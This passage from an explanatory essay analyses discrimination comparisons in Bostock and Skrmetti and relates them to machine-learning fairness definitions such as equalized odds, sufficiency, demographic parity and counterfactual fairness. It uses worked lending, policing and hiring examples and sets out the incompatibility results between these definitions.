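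The employers in *Bostock* objected that this test changed two things at once, because turning Bostock into a woman attracted to men would also change his orientation from gay to straight. To isolate his sex, they argued, one should compare him with a woman attracted to women, whom his employer would also have dismissed. Gorsuch answered that Title VII protects each individual, so an employer who dismisses both a gay man and a lesbian commits two violations rather than none. He added that sex does not have to be the only or main cause of a dismissal. It can be a cause in combination with the sex to which a person is attracted, even if another combination would also have led to dismissal.

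Neither answer shows why one should hold attraction to men constant rather than orientation. The employers argued that if we hold orientation constant, changing Bostock's sex doesn't change the outcome, so sex is not a cause at all, even a minor one. The majority's most useful argument on this point is an example about job roles. An employer who wants to revive 1950s gender roles hires only men as mechanics and only women as secretaries, so he rejects a woman who applies to be a mechanic. Compared with a man who applied for the same job, she has obviously suffered sex discrimination. But the employer could reply that this comparison also changes two things, the applicant's sex and whether the applicant conforms to 1950s gender roles. He could insist on comparing her with a man who applied to be a secretary, whom he would also have rejected.

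The example has the same structure as firm G's policy. The employer's rule fails parity for sex when z is the job, but passes when z is conformity to traditional roles. If we let employers choose attributes that refer to the employee's own sex, we can no longer object to rules that almost everyone regards as discriminatory. In the extreme case, an employer could define z as whether the rule rejects the person. Every fixed rule would then pass, because it rejects everyone in one stratum and accepts everyone in the other. Nothing in the definition of conditional parity rules out this choice of z.

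### The dissenters' four employees

Justice Alito, in a dissent that Justice Thomas joined, accused the majority of rigging the comparison by picking only two employees. He added a woman attracted to women and a man attracted to women, which fills the other row of the table. An employer hostile to gay people would dismiss the gay man and the lesbian. Alito wrote that these two share an attraction to members of their own sex, but not their sex or the sex to which they are attracted, so the shared attraction must be the employer's real motive.

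Knowing about the two extra employees does help us identify the employer's motive. If we know only that an employer dismissed a gay man and kept a straight woman, the motive might be to exclude gay people or to exclude men. Once we learn that the employer also kept a straight man, we can rule out a blanket policy against men. But Alito was looking for the rule that best describes the employer's behaviour, while the majority was looking for any unequal treatment of men and women within a row. An employer can have a policy against gay people and still treat men and women in each row differently, so identifying the motive does not settle which comparison Title VII requires.

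Alito thought that the statute left most of that choice to the employer. He argued that an employer may treat any attribute as a material difference between two employees unless Congress has listed it as a prohibited ground, and so could even refuse to hire Scorpios. On this view, an employer who cares about orientation is entitled to have a court hold it constant. The majority thought an employer could not take orientation into account without also taking sex into account.

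Justice Kavanaugh, in a separate dissent, also imagined four employees: a straight man, a straight woman, a gay man and a lesbian. Their employer has to dismiss two of them for financial reasons. An employer hostile to women dismisses the two women, while one hostile to gay people dismisses the gay man and the lesbian. Kavanaugh regarded these as different biases that cause different harms, and argued that people had distinguished between them in ordinary speech both in 1964 and since.

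In the table, a policy hostile to women dismisses everyone in one column, and a policy hostile to gay people dismisses everyone on one diagonal. Both policies fail a comparison within rows, so that comparison can't distinguish them. If orientation is held constant instead, dismissing the women still fails, but dismissing the gay man and the lesbian passes. Orientation is therefore the more natural choice for someone who wants to classify kinds of prejudice. But under Title VII, a court must decide whether an individual suffered because of sex. It doesn't have to name the employer's prejudice, and a policy classified as a different kind of prejudice may still harm someone because of sex.

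Alito also described an employer who never learns any applicant's sex but has applicants tick a box if they are gay and rejects everyone who ticks it. For years the United States military required people enlisting to fill in a form that asked whether they were homosexual. Alito asked how an employer could intentionally discriminate on the basis of an attribute he did not know. Gorsuch answered with a form that has a single box for applicants who are either Black or Catholic. An employer who rejected everyone who ticked it would still be liable, even without knowing each applicant's race and religion. Alito replied that this was different because race and religion are both on the statute's list, so the employer would be relying on a prohibited ground either way.

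Under conditional parity, using a blind form amounts to choosing the box as z. Everyone who ticks it gets the same treatment, so the employer satisfies conditional parity with respect to sex, and with Gorsuch's box he would satisfy it with respect to race. If z is religion instead, Gorsuch's employer fails with respect to race, because among applicants who are not Catholic he rejects those who are Black and considers the rest. If z is the sex to which a person is attracted, the employer with the box for gay applicants fails with respect to sex in the same way. What the employer knew may matter a great deal for whether he acted intentionally, which Title VII requires in cases of this kind, but it does not determine which applicants to compare.

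The dissenters also had to explain why employers may not dismiss people for having a partner of another race, since lower courts had held that this violates Title VII. Alito accepted that it was race discrimination, but on historical grounds. Bans on interracial relationships were part of a system that kept Black people in an inferior position, whereas he did not see discrimination against gay people as part of a comparable project to subordinate men or women. He conceded that, without the history, it was not easy to see how the lower courts' decisions fitted the words of the statute. The rule has the same form in both cases, so his choice of comparison did not follow from its form alone.

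Philosophers also filed briefs in the case, with one group of philosophy professors supporting the employees and a group of "Scholars of Philosophy" supporting the funeral home.

### Comparing groups or individuals

The majority in *Bostock* also ruled out comparing all women with all men. The relevant sentence of the statute uses the word "individual" three times, and Gorsuch took this to mean that an employer could not defend himself by showing that he treated the sexes equally as groups. In his example, an employer fires Hannah for not being feminine enough and Bob for not being masculine enough. The employer has fired one woman and one man, but he has treated each of them worse because of sex.

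He relied on *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), about an employer that required women to pay more than men into its pension fund. Women live longer on average, so they could expect to draw more from the fund. The employer said it was adjusting for life expectancy to treat women and men equally as classes. The Court ruled against the employer because any individual woman might pay the higher contribution and still die as early as a man.

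*Manhart* also shows that a discriminatory attribute can leave no stratum in which to compare women with men. If z is an expected lifespan that the employer estimates from sex alone, every woman is in one stratum and every man is in another, so the pension scheme satisfies conditional parity, as would any other difference in contributions. An estimate based on each person's health could put women and men in the same stratum, which would allow a real test.

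### Medical treatment in Tennessee

In *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025), the Supreme Court faced a similar choice of comparison under a different law. A 2023 Tennessee statute, SB1, bars healthcare providers from giving minors puberty blockers or hormones for certain purposes. One of these, according to the Court's syllabus, or official summary, is to enable a minor to live as an identity inconsistent with the minor's biological sex. Three families, supported by the Biden administration, argued that the statute classified minors by sex and so violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

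Let the outcome be whether SB1 forbids the treatment, and let a be the minor's sex. Suppose first that z is the identity that the minor wants the treatment to support. Among minors who want to live as boys, SB1 forbids the treatment to those whose sex is female, because the identity is inconsistent with their sex, but the prohibition does not apply to those whose sex is male. Among minors who want to live as girls, the reverse is true, so SB1 fails parity for sex in both strata. Now suppose that z is the medical use of the drug. SB1 passes, because it forbids the drug to minors of both sexes for gender dysphoria, which is distress over a mismatch between sex and gender identity, and allows it to both for certain other conditions.

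The Court adopted the second description. It held that SB1 classifies by age and by medical use, and that each classification needs to meet only the *rational basis* standard, under which judges defer to the legislature (Congressional Research Service, 2025). A classification by sex would have required heightened scrutiny, which demands a stronger justification from the state. The choice of comparison therefore decided how closely the judges examined the law. It would not have decided the outcome by itself, because a law can survive heightened scrutiny, whereas an employer has no such general defence under Title VII for dismissing someone because of sex.

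*Skrmetti* did not overturn *Bostock*. An opinion article, Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Gets Equal Protection Question Right in Skrmetti*, suggests that the majority may have clarified that under *Bostock*, Title VII prohibits employers from accepting behaviour in one sex that they reject in the other, without creating a new protected class. On that reading, employment cases still compare men and women who behave the same way, so the employee's behaviour is the discriminatory attribute.

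In *Bostock*, Gorsuch challenged his readers to write instructions for ticking the box for gay applicants without using "man", "woman", "sex" or a synonym. He took the fact that no one could do so as evidence that the employer's rule depended on sex. In *Skrmetti*, the Biden administration made the same argument about SB1, saying that no one could state its prohibitions without referring to sex. According to SCOTUSblog, the majority answered that a mere reference to sex had never been enough to trigger heightened scrutiny.

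## Which other fairness definitions are special cases?

In the employment and medical treatment cases, judges had to decide which attribute to hold constant. Many fairness definitions for software specify that attribute in advance. These definitions share the same formula and differ only in what they substitute for x and z.

A hypothetical bank can illustrate most of these definitions. In *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) imagine 8,000 mortgage applications. The bank doesn't have time to investigate them all, so software preselects the applicants who seem likely to repay on time. The protected attribute is age group, with 6,000 experienced workers and 2,000 young workers. The applications come from past records, so we know who did repay on time: 2,000 of the experienced workers (33%) and 200 of the young workers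 (10%). These shares are the groups' *base rates*. The table compares three classifiers the bank might use. Its last two rows follow from the paper's counts.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B | Classifier C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preselected among repayers, experienced | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| Preselected among repayers, young | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| Preselected among non-repayers, experienced | 30% | 30% | 10% |
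| Preselected among non-repayers, young | 30% | 30% | 26% |
| Preselected overall, experienced | 30% | 43% | 30% |
| Preselected overall, young | 30% | 34% | 30% |
| Repaid among the preselected, experienced | 33% | 54% | 78% |
| Repaid among the preselected, young | 10% | 21% | 23% |

### What takes the place of x and z

In every definition below, a is the protected attribute.

| Definition | Outcome x | Discriminatory attribute z |
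|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity, or independence | Decision or prediction | None |
| Conditional statistical parity | Decision or prediction | Attributes that someone has chosen as legitimate |
| Equalized odds, or separation | Prediction | True result |
| Equal opportunity | Prediction | True result, favourable value only |
| Predictive equality | Prediction | True result, unfavourable value only |
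| Sufficiency | True result | Prediction |
| Predictive parity | True result | Prediction, positive value only |
| Equal accuracy | Whether the prediction is correct | None |

*Conditional statistical parity* is the most familiar case. Examples are comparing Berkeley applicants within departments and comparing bonuses within posts. In both, the decision maker could know z at the time. Conditional parity is more general because x and z can be any variables, including ones that nobody knows until later.

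*Equalized odds* uses a z of that kind, the true result y. It requires ŷ ⊥ a | y, where ŷ is the prediction. The bank must preselect the same share of each age group among people who go on to repay, and likewise among people who do not. Classifiers A and B meet this requirement. *Equal opportunity* applies it only to people with the favourable result, here the repayers. Ritov and colleagues present equal opportunity as a relaxation for lending, where people who will not default should have an equal chance of a loan whatever their race. Classifier C satisfies equal opportunity but not equalized odds, because among workers who will not repay, it preselects 26% of the young and 10% of the experienced.

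*Sufficiency* swaps the prediction and the true result, so that y ⊥ a | ŷ. Among people who receive the same prediction, the same share of each group must repay. All three classifiers fail this test. For example, 54% of the experienced workers that classifier B preselects repay, compared with 21% of the young workers it preselects. A special case of sufficiency is *calibration* within groups, where the prediction is a probability and, in every group, the share of people who repay at each score equals that score.

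After the exchange, the same formula tests what a prediction means rather than how the bank treats people. Grazioso and colleagues describe equalized odds as taking the point of view of the person under evaluation, and sufficiency as taking that of the decision maker, who wants a prediction to be equally reliable for everyone. The term "discriminatory attribute" fits sufficiency less well, since the bank does not choose who repays.

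The same name can refer to different formulas. Vologdin and colleagues use "equality of opportunity" for a condition that must hold for both true outcomes, which is equalized odds. Their "predictive parity" must hold for every predicted value, so it is sufficiency.

### Cannabis charges in Washington State

Ritov and colleagues use drug policing to argue that equalized odds can be a better standard than demographic parity. According to an American Civil Liberties Union figure they cite, a Black adult in Washington State was 2.8 times as likely as a White adult to face a misdemeanour cannabis charge. This figure compares all Black adults with all White adults, so it shows a violation of demographic parity. Ritov and colleagues object that the share of people who use cannabis may differ between the two groups.

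Let x be whether the police charge a person and z whether that person uses cannabis. As an invented example, suppose 30% of Black adults and 10% of White adults use it, and the police charge every user and nobody else. Black adults are then three times as likely to face a charge, which violates demographic parity. Equalized odds still holds, because the police charge 100% of users and 0% of non-users in both groups. Any perfect predictor of z satisfies equalized odds, because it gives the same prediction to everyone with the same value of z.

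The ratio of 2.8 therefore cannot prove by itself that the police treat Black and White users differently, but the example does not show that they treat them alike either. Ritov and colleagues take the ACLU's figure from a 2016 work by Jensen and Roussell and do not give either group's rate of cannabis use, which is needed to settle the question. If the police charge only users, and the same share of users in each group, cannabis use would have to be 2.8 times as common among Black adults to produce this ratio. If the two groups used cannabis at similar rates, a Black user would be about 2.8 times as likely to be charged as a White user, and policing would violate equalized odds too.

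### Why the definitions conflict

Classifier B satisfies equalized odds but preselects 43% of experienced workers and 34% of young workers. To see why, let p₁ and p₂ be the two base rates, T the share of repayers that the classifier preselects, and F the share of non-repayers. Under equalized odds, T and F are the same for both groups. Group 1's overall rate is p₁T + (1 − p₁)F, and group 2's is p₂T + (1 − p₂)F. The difference is

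(p₁ − p₂) × (T − F).

This is the earlier two-stratum formula, with repayers and non-repayers as the strata. For classifier B it gives (0.333 − 0.1) × (0.7 − 0.3), or about 9 percentage points. Demographic parity requires the difference to be zero, so either the base rates are equal or T equals F. If T equals F, the classifier preselects repayers and non-repayers at the same rate, so its predictions carry no information about repayment. Classifier A satisfies both definitions in this way.

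The proof relies on there being only two possible true results. With three or more, equalized odds and demographic parity can both hold. Suppose the strata in the earlier example were not three departments but the low, middling or high grades that students go on to earn. Both definitions would hold, even though men's and women's grades differed and admission was still related to a student's grades. Grazioso and colleagues show that such cases occur exactly when the differences between the groups' true results cancel out in the classifier's predictions. They expect this to happen very rarely unless someone arranges it.

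Equalized odds and sufficiency also conflict. Conditional independence works in both directions: if group membership tells us nothing about the prediction once we know the true result, then the prediction tells us nothing about group membership once we know the true result. Equalized odds therefore gives

P(a | ŷ, y) = P(a | y),

and sufficiency gives

P(a | ŷ, y) = P(a | ŷ).

So P(a | y) = P(a | ŷ) for every combination of prediction and result that occurs. Now consider one prediction, "preselected", and suppose that some preselected people repay and others do not. Then

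P(young | repaid) = P(young | preselected) = P(young | did not repay).

A classifier that produces every combination of prediction and result can satisfy both definitions only if young workers make up the same share of repayers as of non-repayers, which means the base rates are equal. At the bank, they are 200 of 2,200 repayers (9%) and 1,800 of 5,800 non-repayers (31%), so no such classifier can satisfy both.

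This argument needs only one prediction that occurs with every true outcome, a weaker condition that Grazioso and colleagues also use in their general proof. A perfect predictor does not meet this condition, because nobody it preselects fails to repay, and it satisfies both equalized odds and sufficiency even when base rates differ. A yes-or-no classifier that is right about some people and wrong about others cannot satisfy both when base rates differ.

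This was the conflict over COMPAS, in which ProPublica held the true result constant and Northpointe held the prediction constant. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) traces such conflicts to the 1960s and 1970s, when work on tests for schools and employers produced rival definitions of fairness that no test could satisfy all at once. After ProPublica's report, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a version of this result for risk scores. If base rates differ between two groups, a score that does not predict perfectly cannot be calibrated within each group and also have the same average in both groups, both among people who reoffend and among people who do not.

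The remaining pair, demographic parity and sufficiency, always conflicts when base rates differ between groups. The previous section showed that if x satisfies parity given z, and z is independent of a, then x satisfies demographic parity. Let x be the true result and z the prediction. The first condition is then sufficiency, and the second is demographic parity for the prediction. Together they imply that the true result has the same distribution in every group. Even a perfect predictor violates demographic parity when base rates differ, because it selects more people from the group with the higher base rate.

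### How large the conflict is

Exact compliance with two definitions may be impossible while approximate compliance is easy. Matsui Smola and Smola measure the trade-off between demographic parity and equalized odds. For a yes-or-no decision, let g be the gap between the groups' overall selection rates, and let h be the larger of the gaps in T and in F. Then in each group

|T − F| ≤ (g + h) / |p₁ − p₂|.

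The left-hand side measures how well the decision separates repayers from non-repayers. Classifier B has g = 9.3 points and h = 0, and the base rates differ by 23.3 points, so T − F can be at most 0.4, which is its actual value. If the base rates differed by only 5 points, the same classifier would have a selection gap of 2 points. The difference in base rates therefore matters when judging a claim that two definitions are incompatible.

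Matsui Smola and Smola also computed the best achievable trade-off on two sets of income records and on COMPAS data. Requiring exactly equal error rates made predictions less accurate for the group whose results were easier to predict, without improving them for the other group. Decisions about that other group remained as informative as any threshold on the score could make them. This held in all 30 tests, which used ten random splits of each dataset.

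A perfect predictor satisfies equalized odds, so fairness in this sense does not always reduce accuracy. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (Xu, 2026) identifies conditions under which it must. Suppose that, once we know the true result, the other inputs give no further information about group membership, and that the groups overlap in their true results. Then a predictor can be more informative than the best one that ignores the protected attribute only if it violates equalized odds. Xu acknowledges that the first condition may fail for raw data. On one set of income records, though, only models that violated equalized odds to some degree exceeded the level that Xu's models reached without the protected attribute.

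Developers cannot avoid these conflicts by removing group information from the inputs. If learned features have the same distribution in every group, so do all predictions that use only those features. Parikh and colleagues point out that sufficiency must then fail when base rates differ. For two groups with different base rates and two possible true results, Matsui Smola and Smola show that features carry no information about the result if their distribution is the same in both groups, overall and for each result.

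Their title refers to the broader claim that satisfying a finite list of fairness criteria never proves a model fair. If the data of two groups differ in any way, a model can pass every test on the list and fail another. This is a good reason to distrust general certificates of fairness. But under the theorem, any difference between the groups' data counts as potentially unfair, even one that a decision maker may legitimately consider. A claim that names x, a and z can be much narrower. Equalized odds, for example, requires only two comparisons when there are two groups and both the prediction and the true result are yes-or-no.

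### The case for demographic parity

These definitions conflict, and many researchers have dismissed demographic parity. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) describes two objections, both from the 2016 paper in which Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed equalized odds. The first is that demographic parity is too weak, because a bank could satisfy it by preselecting the 30% of experienced workers most likely to repay and a random 30% of young workers. The second is that it is too strong, because it rules out a perfect predictor whenever base rates differ, as in the cannabis example.

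Räz (2021), in *Group Fairness*, finds the arguments against demographic parity rather weak. The first objection shows only that demographic parity is not enough by itself. Equalized odds has a similar gap, because it allows a classifier to preselect the wealthiest 70% of repayers in one group and a random 70% of repayers in the other.

The second objection depends on the true result being a fair standard. Grazioso and colleagues call equalized odds and sufficiency "conservative" because a perfect predictor satisfies both, so neither requires any change to existing differences in the true results. Demographic parity does require a change, and whether that is a fault depends on where the differences come from.

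Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, discuss Reuben Binns's example in which women have worse repayment records than men. Lenders may have allowed men to delay payments, so that equally reliable men and women have different records and the bank measures women wrongly. Alternatively, the records may be accurate, but women may be more likely to be single parents, which makes repayment harder. The difference may then result from an unjust society. In either case, one can argue that women should not be disadvantaged by something they are not responsible for.

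This suggests that demographic parity should be required exactly when the groups were born with equal potential and their later differences come from either mismeasurement or injustice. Applying this rule requires a theory of justice, because people disagree about which differences are unjust. Some philosophers, for instance, hold that the advantages children gain when their parents read them bedtime stories are not unjust, even if the habit is more common in some cultures than in others. Hertweck and colleagues also give two counterexamples to the rule and conclude that knowing whether the differences between groups are just is not enough to decide whether to require demographic parity. The effects of a decision also matter, since a mortgage may harm a borrower who can't repay it, even if injustice is the reason they can't.

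Demographic parity is also practical because an auditor can check it without knowing any true results. According to Bargh and colleagues, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights calls for such a check when an organisation uses profiling to select people for closer investigation. The check compares each group's share of the selected people with its share of the population, and Bargh and colleagues prove that the two match exactly when demographic parity holds. They recommend looking at base rates before relying on demographic parity. For example, Classifier C preselects 30% of each age group, but it does so by wrongly preselecting a much larger share of the young workers who will not repay.

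A rule of thumb in US federal guidelines from 1978 applies an approximate version of demographic parity to hiring. If one group's hiring rate is less than four fifths of another's, the employer may be liable for discrimination. A hiring tool with classifier B's selection rates, 34% and 43%, would have a ratio of 78%, just below the 80% threshold, even though it satisfied equalized odds.

### Rules that ignore the protected attribute

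The bank could instead leave age group out of the software's inputs. Ritov and colleagues define *functional blindness* as a property of the decision rule δ:

δ(a₁, z) = δ(a₂, z) for any two values a₁ and a₂ of a and every value of z.

A blind rule always satisfies conditional parity given z, where z is all the other inputs together. Everyone in a stratum has the same inputs, so the rule gives them all the same output, whatever their group. If the rule also uses a random draw unrelated to a, everyone in the stratum faces the same probabilities.

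This guarantee can be empty. Suppose an employer looks only at applicants' zip codes and interviews 60% of those from the north of a city and 20% of those from the south. If 90% of White applicants live in the north and 90% of Black applicants live in the south, the employer interviews 56% of White applicants and 24% of Black applicants. Parity given zip code holds only because it allows the employer to differentiate by zip code, which is a proxy for race in this city. Similarly, COMPAS satisfies parity given its inputs because it does not use race, but this does not imply that its errors fall equally on Black and White defendants.

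Conditional parity also does not require blindness when z is something other than the full set of inputs. The method Hardt et al. proposed for reaching equalized odds can apply a separate threshold to each group, which requires knowing the group. It uses the protected attribute to give people with the same true outcome the same chances. A firm that wants both blindness and equalized odds may have to choose between them.

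### Comparing similar individuals

*Individual fairness*, which Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, does not compare groups at all. It requires a decision rule to treat similar people similarly:

d(ℒ(δ(u)), ℒ(δ(v))) ≤ ε D(u, v) for any two people u and v.

The left-hand side is the distance d between the two people's outcome distributions. On the right, the *similarity metric* D measures how different the two people are in the respects that matter, and ε sets how quickly treatment may change as people become less alike. Suppose D is the difference between two applicants' credit scores divided by 1,000, ε is 1, and d is total variation distance. If their scores are 50 points apart, their chances of a loan may differ by at most 5 percentage points.

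The metric D determines who is compared with whom, as the discriminatory attribute z does in conditional parity. We could imitate strata by setting D to zero between people with the same z and to a very large number between all others. Every senior employee in the bonus scheme would then need to have the same chance of a bonus. Conditional parity requires only that senior men and senior women, as groups, have the same bonus rate, so the firm could reward its best performers as long as this produced the same rate for both sexes. With this choice of D, individual fairness therefore implies conditional parity, but the converse does not hold.

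Individual fairness can limit differences between strata, which conditional parity never does, however the strata are chosen. A lender that treats each credit score as its own stratum could satisfy conditional parity while approving everyone with a score of 700 and rejecting everyone with 699. Individual fairness rules this out if its metric is based on the distance between scores.

But someone has to supply the metric, and one that counted a difference of sex as a large distance would permit almost any difference in treatment between men and women. Dwork and colleagues suggested that a regulator or civil rights organisations could propose a metric and leave it open to revision. Grazioso and colleagues doubt that people will often agree on one. They compare the problem to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's point that the principle of treating like cases alike is empty until someone decides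 which likenesses count. Conditional parity requires a similar but simpler decision, because someone has to choose a list of attributes rather than a distance between every two people.

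## Can conditional parity express causal claims?

Most of the definitions so far compare one group with another. A court may instead want to know whether an employer would have treated the same employee differently if her sex had been different, as in the but-for test of *Bostock*. We can't observe this directly in payroll data, because no employee appears there as both a woman and a man. Ritov and colleagues argue that conditional parity can still express such claims if we apply it to a model of how the data came about.

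### A model that we can change

Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, imagine an applicant who sues a company for religious discrimination. The company hires only people with higher education and ignores religion, but in this imaginary society education makes people less religious. A simplified graph has two arrows, each running from a cause to its effect:

religion ← education → hiring

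A *structural equation model* consists of such a graph, an equation for each variable that determines it from its causes, and a probability distribution for the background factors, which the equations don't determine. Here the equation for hiring uses only education, while the equation for religion uses education and a background factor for everything else that makes a person religious.

Suppose 100 of 200 applicants have higher education. Of those 100, 20 are religious, compared with 80 of the other 100. The company hires 20 of the 100 religious applicants and 80 of the 100 non-religious ones.

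An *intervention* replaces the equation for one variable and leaves the others as they were. If we make every applicant religious, or every applicant non-religious, nobody's education changes, so the company still hires the same 100 people. Religion therefore has no effect on hiring in this model, but it still predicts hiring well because education is a common cause of both. A *counterfactual* applies the same procedure to one person. We keep her background factors, change her protected attribute and recalculate everything that depends on it.

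### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues proposed a definition based on this idea in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). It requires that

ℒ(ŷ(a₁) | e) = ℒ(ŷ(a₂) | e) for any two values a₁ and a₂ of a.

Here ŷ(a₁) is the prediction after an intervention that sets a to a₁, and e is the *evidence*, or what we have observed about the person in the actual world. We use the evidence to learn about her background factors.

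Ritov and colleagues turn this into conditional parity by adding a lottery. Take a second copy of the model with the same background factors, so that it contains the same people, but assign each person's protected attribute at random. Call the assigned value a′ and the resulting prediction ŷ′. For everyone who draws a₁, ŷ′ is the same thing as ŷ(a₁). The draw is also unrelated to anyone's background factors, so the people who draw a₁ are, apart from chance, just like everyone else with the same evidence. Therefore

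ℒ(ŷ′ | e, a′ = a₁) = ℒ(ŷ(a₁) | e),

and the same holds for a₂. Counterfactual fairness makes the right-hand sides equal for a₁ and a₂, so the left-hand sides are equal too. In other words, ŷ′ ⊥ a′ | e, which is conditional parity with e in the place of z. The odds in the lottery don't matter as long as every value has some chance.

The rewriting is correct, but nobody can observe a′ or ŷ′, so an auditor needs the model as well as the data to check this kind of parity.

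Naming an attribute as part of the evidence e helps identify the person but, unlike naming it as a discriminatory attribute, does not permit the university to differentiate by it. Suppose that e includes the department to which a woman applied at Berkeley. If she had been a man, she might have applied to a different department and got in. Under counterfactual fairness, that difference counts against the university even if every department treats women and men alike. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that in a model of Berkeley without hidden common causes, counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity. Under that assumption, the gap between 44% and 35% would be enough to show a violation. To permit differentiation by department, we would need a version of the definition that exempts some of the paths from sex to admission.

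Counterfactual fairness can also give different predictions to people with the same record. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic imagined a law school applicant with a disability that halves the time available for study. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, compares such an applicant with a non-disabled one who has the same test score. Suppose both scored 160, but the disabled applicant would have scored 168 without the disability and the non-disabled applicant would have scored 150 with it. A predictor that averages each person's two scores gives the disabled applicant 164 and the other 155. It is counterfactually fair because neither average depends on which score is the real one. Conditional parity with the test score as z would instead require equal treatment of disabled and non-disabled applicants who scored 160. Silva, who co-wrote *Counterfactual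 Fairness*, concedes that the disabled applicant may also find the course harder, so a higher prediction may not benefit them.

### Disabled drivers

Ritov and colleagues propose a second causal definition, *equalized counterfactual odds*. It applies equalized odds, which compares people with the same true result, to the model with the lottery:

ℒ(ŷ′ | y′ = y, a′ = a₁) = ℒ(ŷ′ | y′ = y, a′ = a₂) for any a₁, a₂ and y.

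Here y′ is the true result after the lottery, so it may depend on the value a person draws. Counterfactual fairness instead uses evidence from the world before the lottery.

Their example is a system that predicts accident risk from driving records. Poor drivers have worse records, more accidents in the future and, because accidents injure people, more disabilities. Disability itself affects nothing in this model:

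disability ← ability → record → prediction

Ability also has an arrow to future accidents, the true result. In an invented example, suppose 75 of 150 poor drivers and 25 of 250 good drivers are disabled. 60% of poor drivers and 20% of good drivers will have an accident, whether or not they are disabled. Suppose also that records reveal ability perfectly and that the system marks all poor drivers as high risk.

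| Share marked as high risk | Disabled | Not disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Actual data, no accident | 60% | 14% |
| Actual data, accident | 90% | 50% |
| Disability assigned at random, no accident | 23% | 23% |
| Disability assigned at random, accident | 64% | 64% |

The system fails ordinary equalized odds because, among people who avoid an accident, the disabled ones are more often poor drivers who were lucky. This difference disappears once the lottery removes the link between ability and disability, so the system satisfies equalized counterfactual odds. Ritov and colleagues think the counterfactual result is the right one because the system doesn't penalise good drivers who are disabled.

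An auditor could reach that verdict without a causal model by using driving ability as z, since the system treats all poor drivers alike and all good drivers alike. The causal version helps when nobody can measure ability, but the auditor then has to assume that ability is what links disability with bad records.

It is also too permissive, because it allows every gap that comes from a common cause. Zhang and Bareinboim classify such gaps as "spurious" discrimination and measure them separately from direct and indirect effects. They mention that redlining, in which lenders or insurers refuse business in certain areas, can produce such a gap. In their hiring example, they stipulate that education is critical to the business. Without some such justification, showing that religion has no effect on hiring would not settle whether the company may hire so few religious people.

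### The church and the atheist

Ritov and colleagues' other example is a church hiring priests. An applicant's talent for the work, u, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2. The protected attribute a is 1 for Christians and 0 for everyone else. The church calculates a score z = a × u and hires anyone who scores at least 1.8.

A Christian's score equals his talent, so he has a (2 − 1.8)/2 = 10% chance of being hired. A non-Christian always scores zero and is never hired. We can't infer anything about his talent from that score, so his chance would have been 10% if he had been Christian, and the process is therefore not counterfactually fair. An atheist with a talent of 1.9, for example, would certainly have been hired if he had been Christian.

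The church's decision does satisfy equalized counterfactual odds, according to Ritov and colleagues, because it depends on religion only through the score. Their example has no separate true result, so they use the score in its place. But every score above zero belongs to a Christian, and practically every zero belongs to a non-Christian, so the test has practically no applicants of different religions with the same score to compare. The church would pass even if it ignored the scores and decided by asking applicants their religion.

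If we use talent as the true result instead, the process fails, because at a talent of 1.9 the church hires Christians and rejects everyone else. The verdict depends on whether being Christian is part of being a good priest, and many people would say it is. But a firm could score its engineers by multiplying ability by zero for women, and the mathematics would be identical. Equalized counterfactual odds is therefore acceptable only when the true result is a fair standard. Ritov and colleagues consider it an advantage that perfect prediction always satisfies their definition, but a perfect prediction of the firm's scores would exclude every woman.

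### Can sex or race change on its own?

All these calculations assume that we can change a person's protected attribute and leave the rest of the model intact. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) argues that this assumption rests on a mistaken view of what sex and race are.

They criticize *modularity*, the assumption that each arrow in a causal graph stands for a separate mechanism that we could change without disturbing the others. The usual graph for Berkeley has arrows from sex to department, from department to admission, and from sex directly to admission. To isolate the direct effect, a researcher holds the department fixed and changes the applicant's sex. This assumes that sex would still be the same thing if it had no connection with the choice of department.

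Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare sex with religion. Attending Sunday Mass and believing in the resurrection are part of what Catholicism is, even though someone could draw a graph in which being Catholic causes them. If all Catholics attended a synagogue on Saturdays instead, "Catholic" would no longer mean the same thing, so we could not assume that being Catholic still had its other effects. They think the association between men and mathematics is likewise part of what sex means in our society.

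They also imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and perhaps cruel, but it is not the same kind of wrong as sex discrimination, since earlobes make no difference to how people live. If society began to steer people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, rejecting them would become discrimination in the relevant sense. On this view, sex discrimination is wrong because of the patterns that researchers treat as separate effects of sex.

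Even someone who accepts causal models of race has to decide what else would change if a person's race were different. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, describe Bob, a Black defendant whom a court considers high risk. A White Bob might have had White parents, or White grandparents as well. He might have grown up in the same majority-Black neighbourhood or a different one. Each choice may lead to a different prediction.

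One solution is to change only what the decision maker perceives. Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, imagine replacing "white" with "Black" in the arrest report that a prosecutor reads. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, imagine putting a different civilian, with their own skin tone, dialect and clothing, into the same police encounter. Silva dismisses as an "old favorite zombie" the argument that race cannot be a cause because it has many aspects.

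An experimenter can change a word in a report, so the effect of changing it is well defined. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann could reply that the word affects the prosecutor only because of everything people associate with race, and they extend their criticism to most interpretations of audit studies. That limits what we can conclude about race in general, but not about whether this prosecutor would have charged the same person under a different description. Their objection is a bigger problem for counterfactual fairness, which requires imagining a whole alternative life for Bob. It also applies to ordinary conditional parity, since they see the same mistake in adjusting for attributes that correlate with sex. Treating the department as z sets aside something that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann consider part of sex.

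### People whom the police have already stopped

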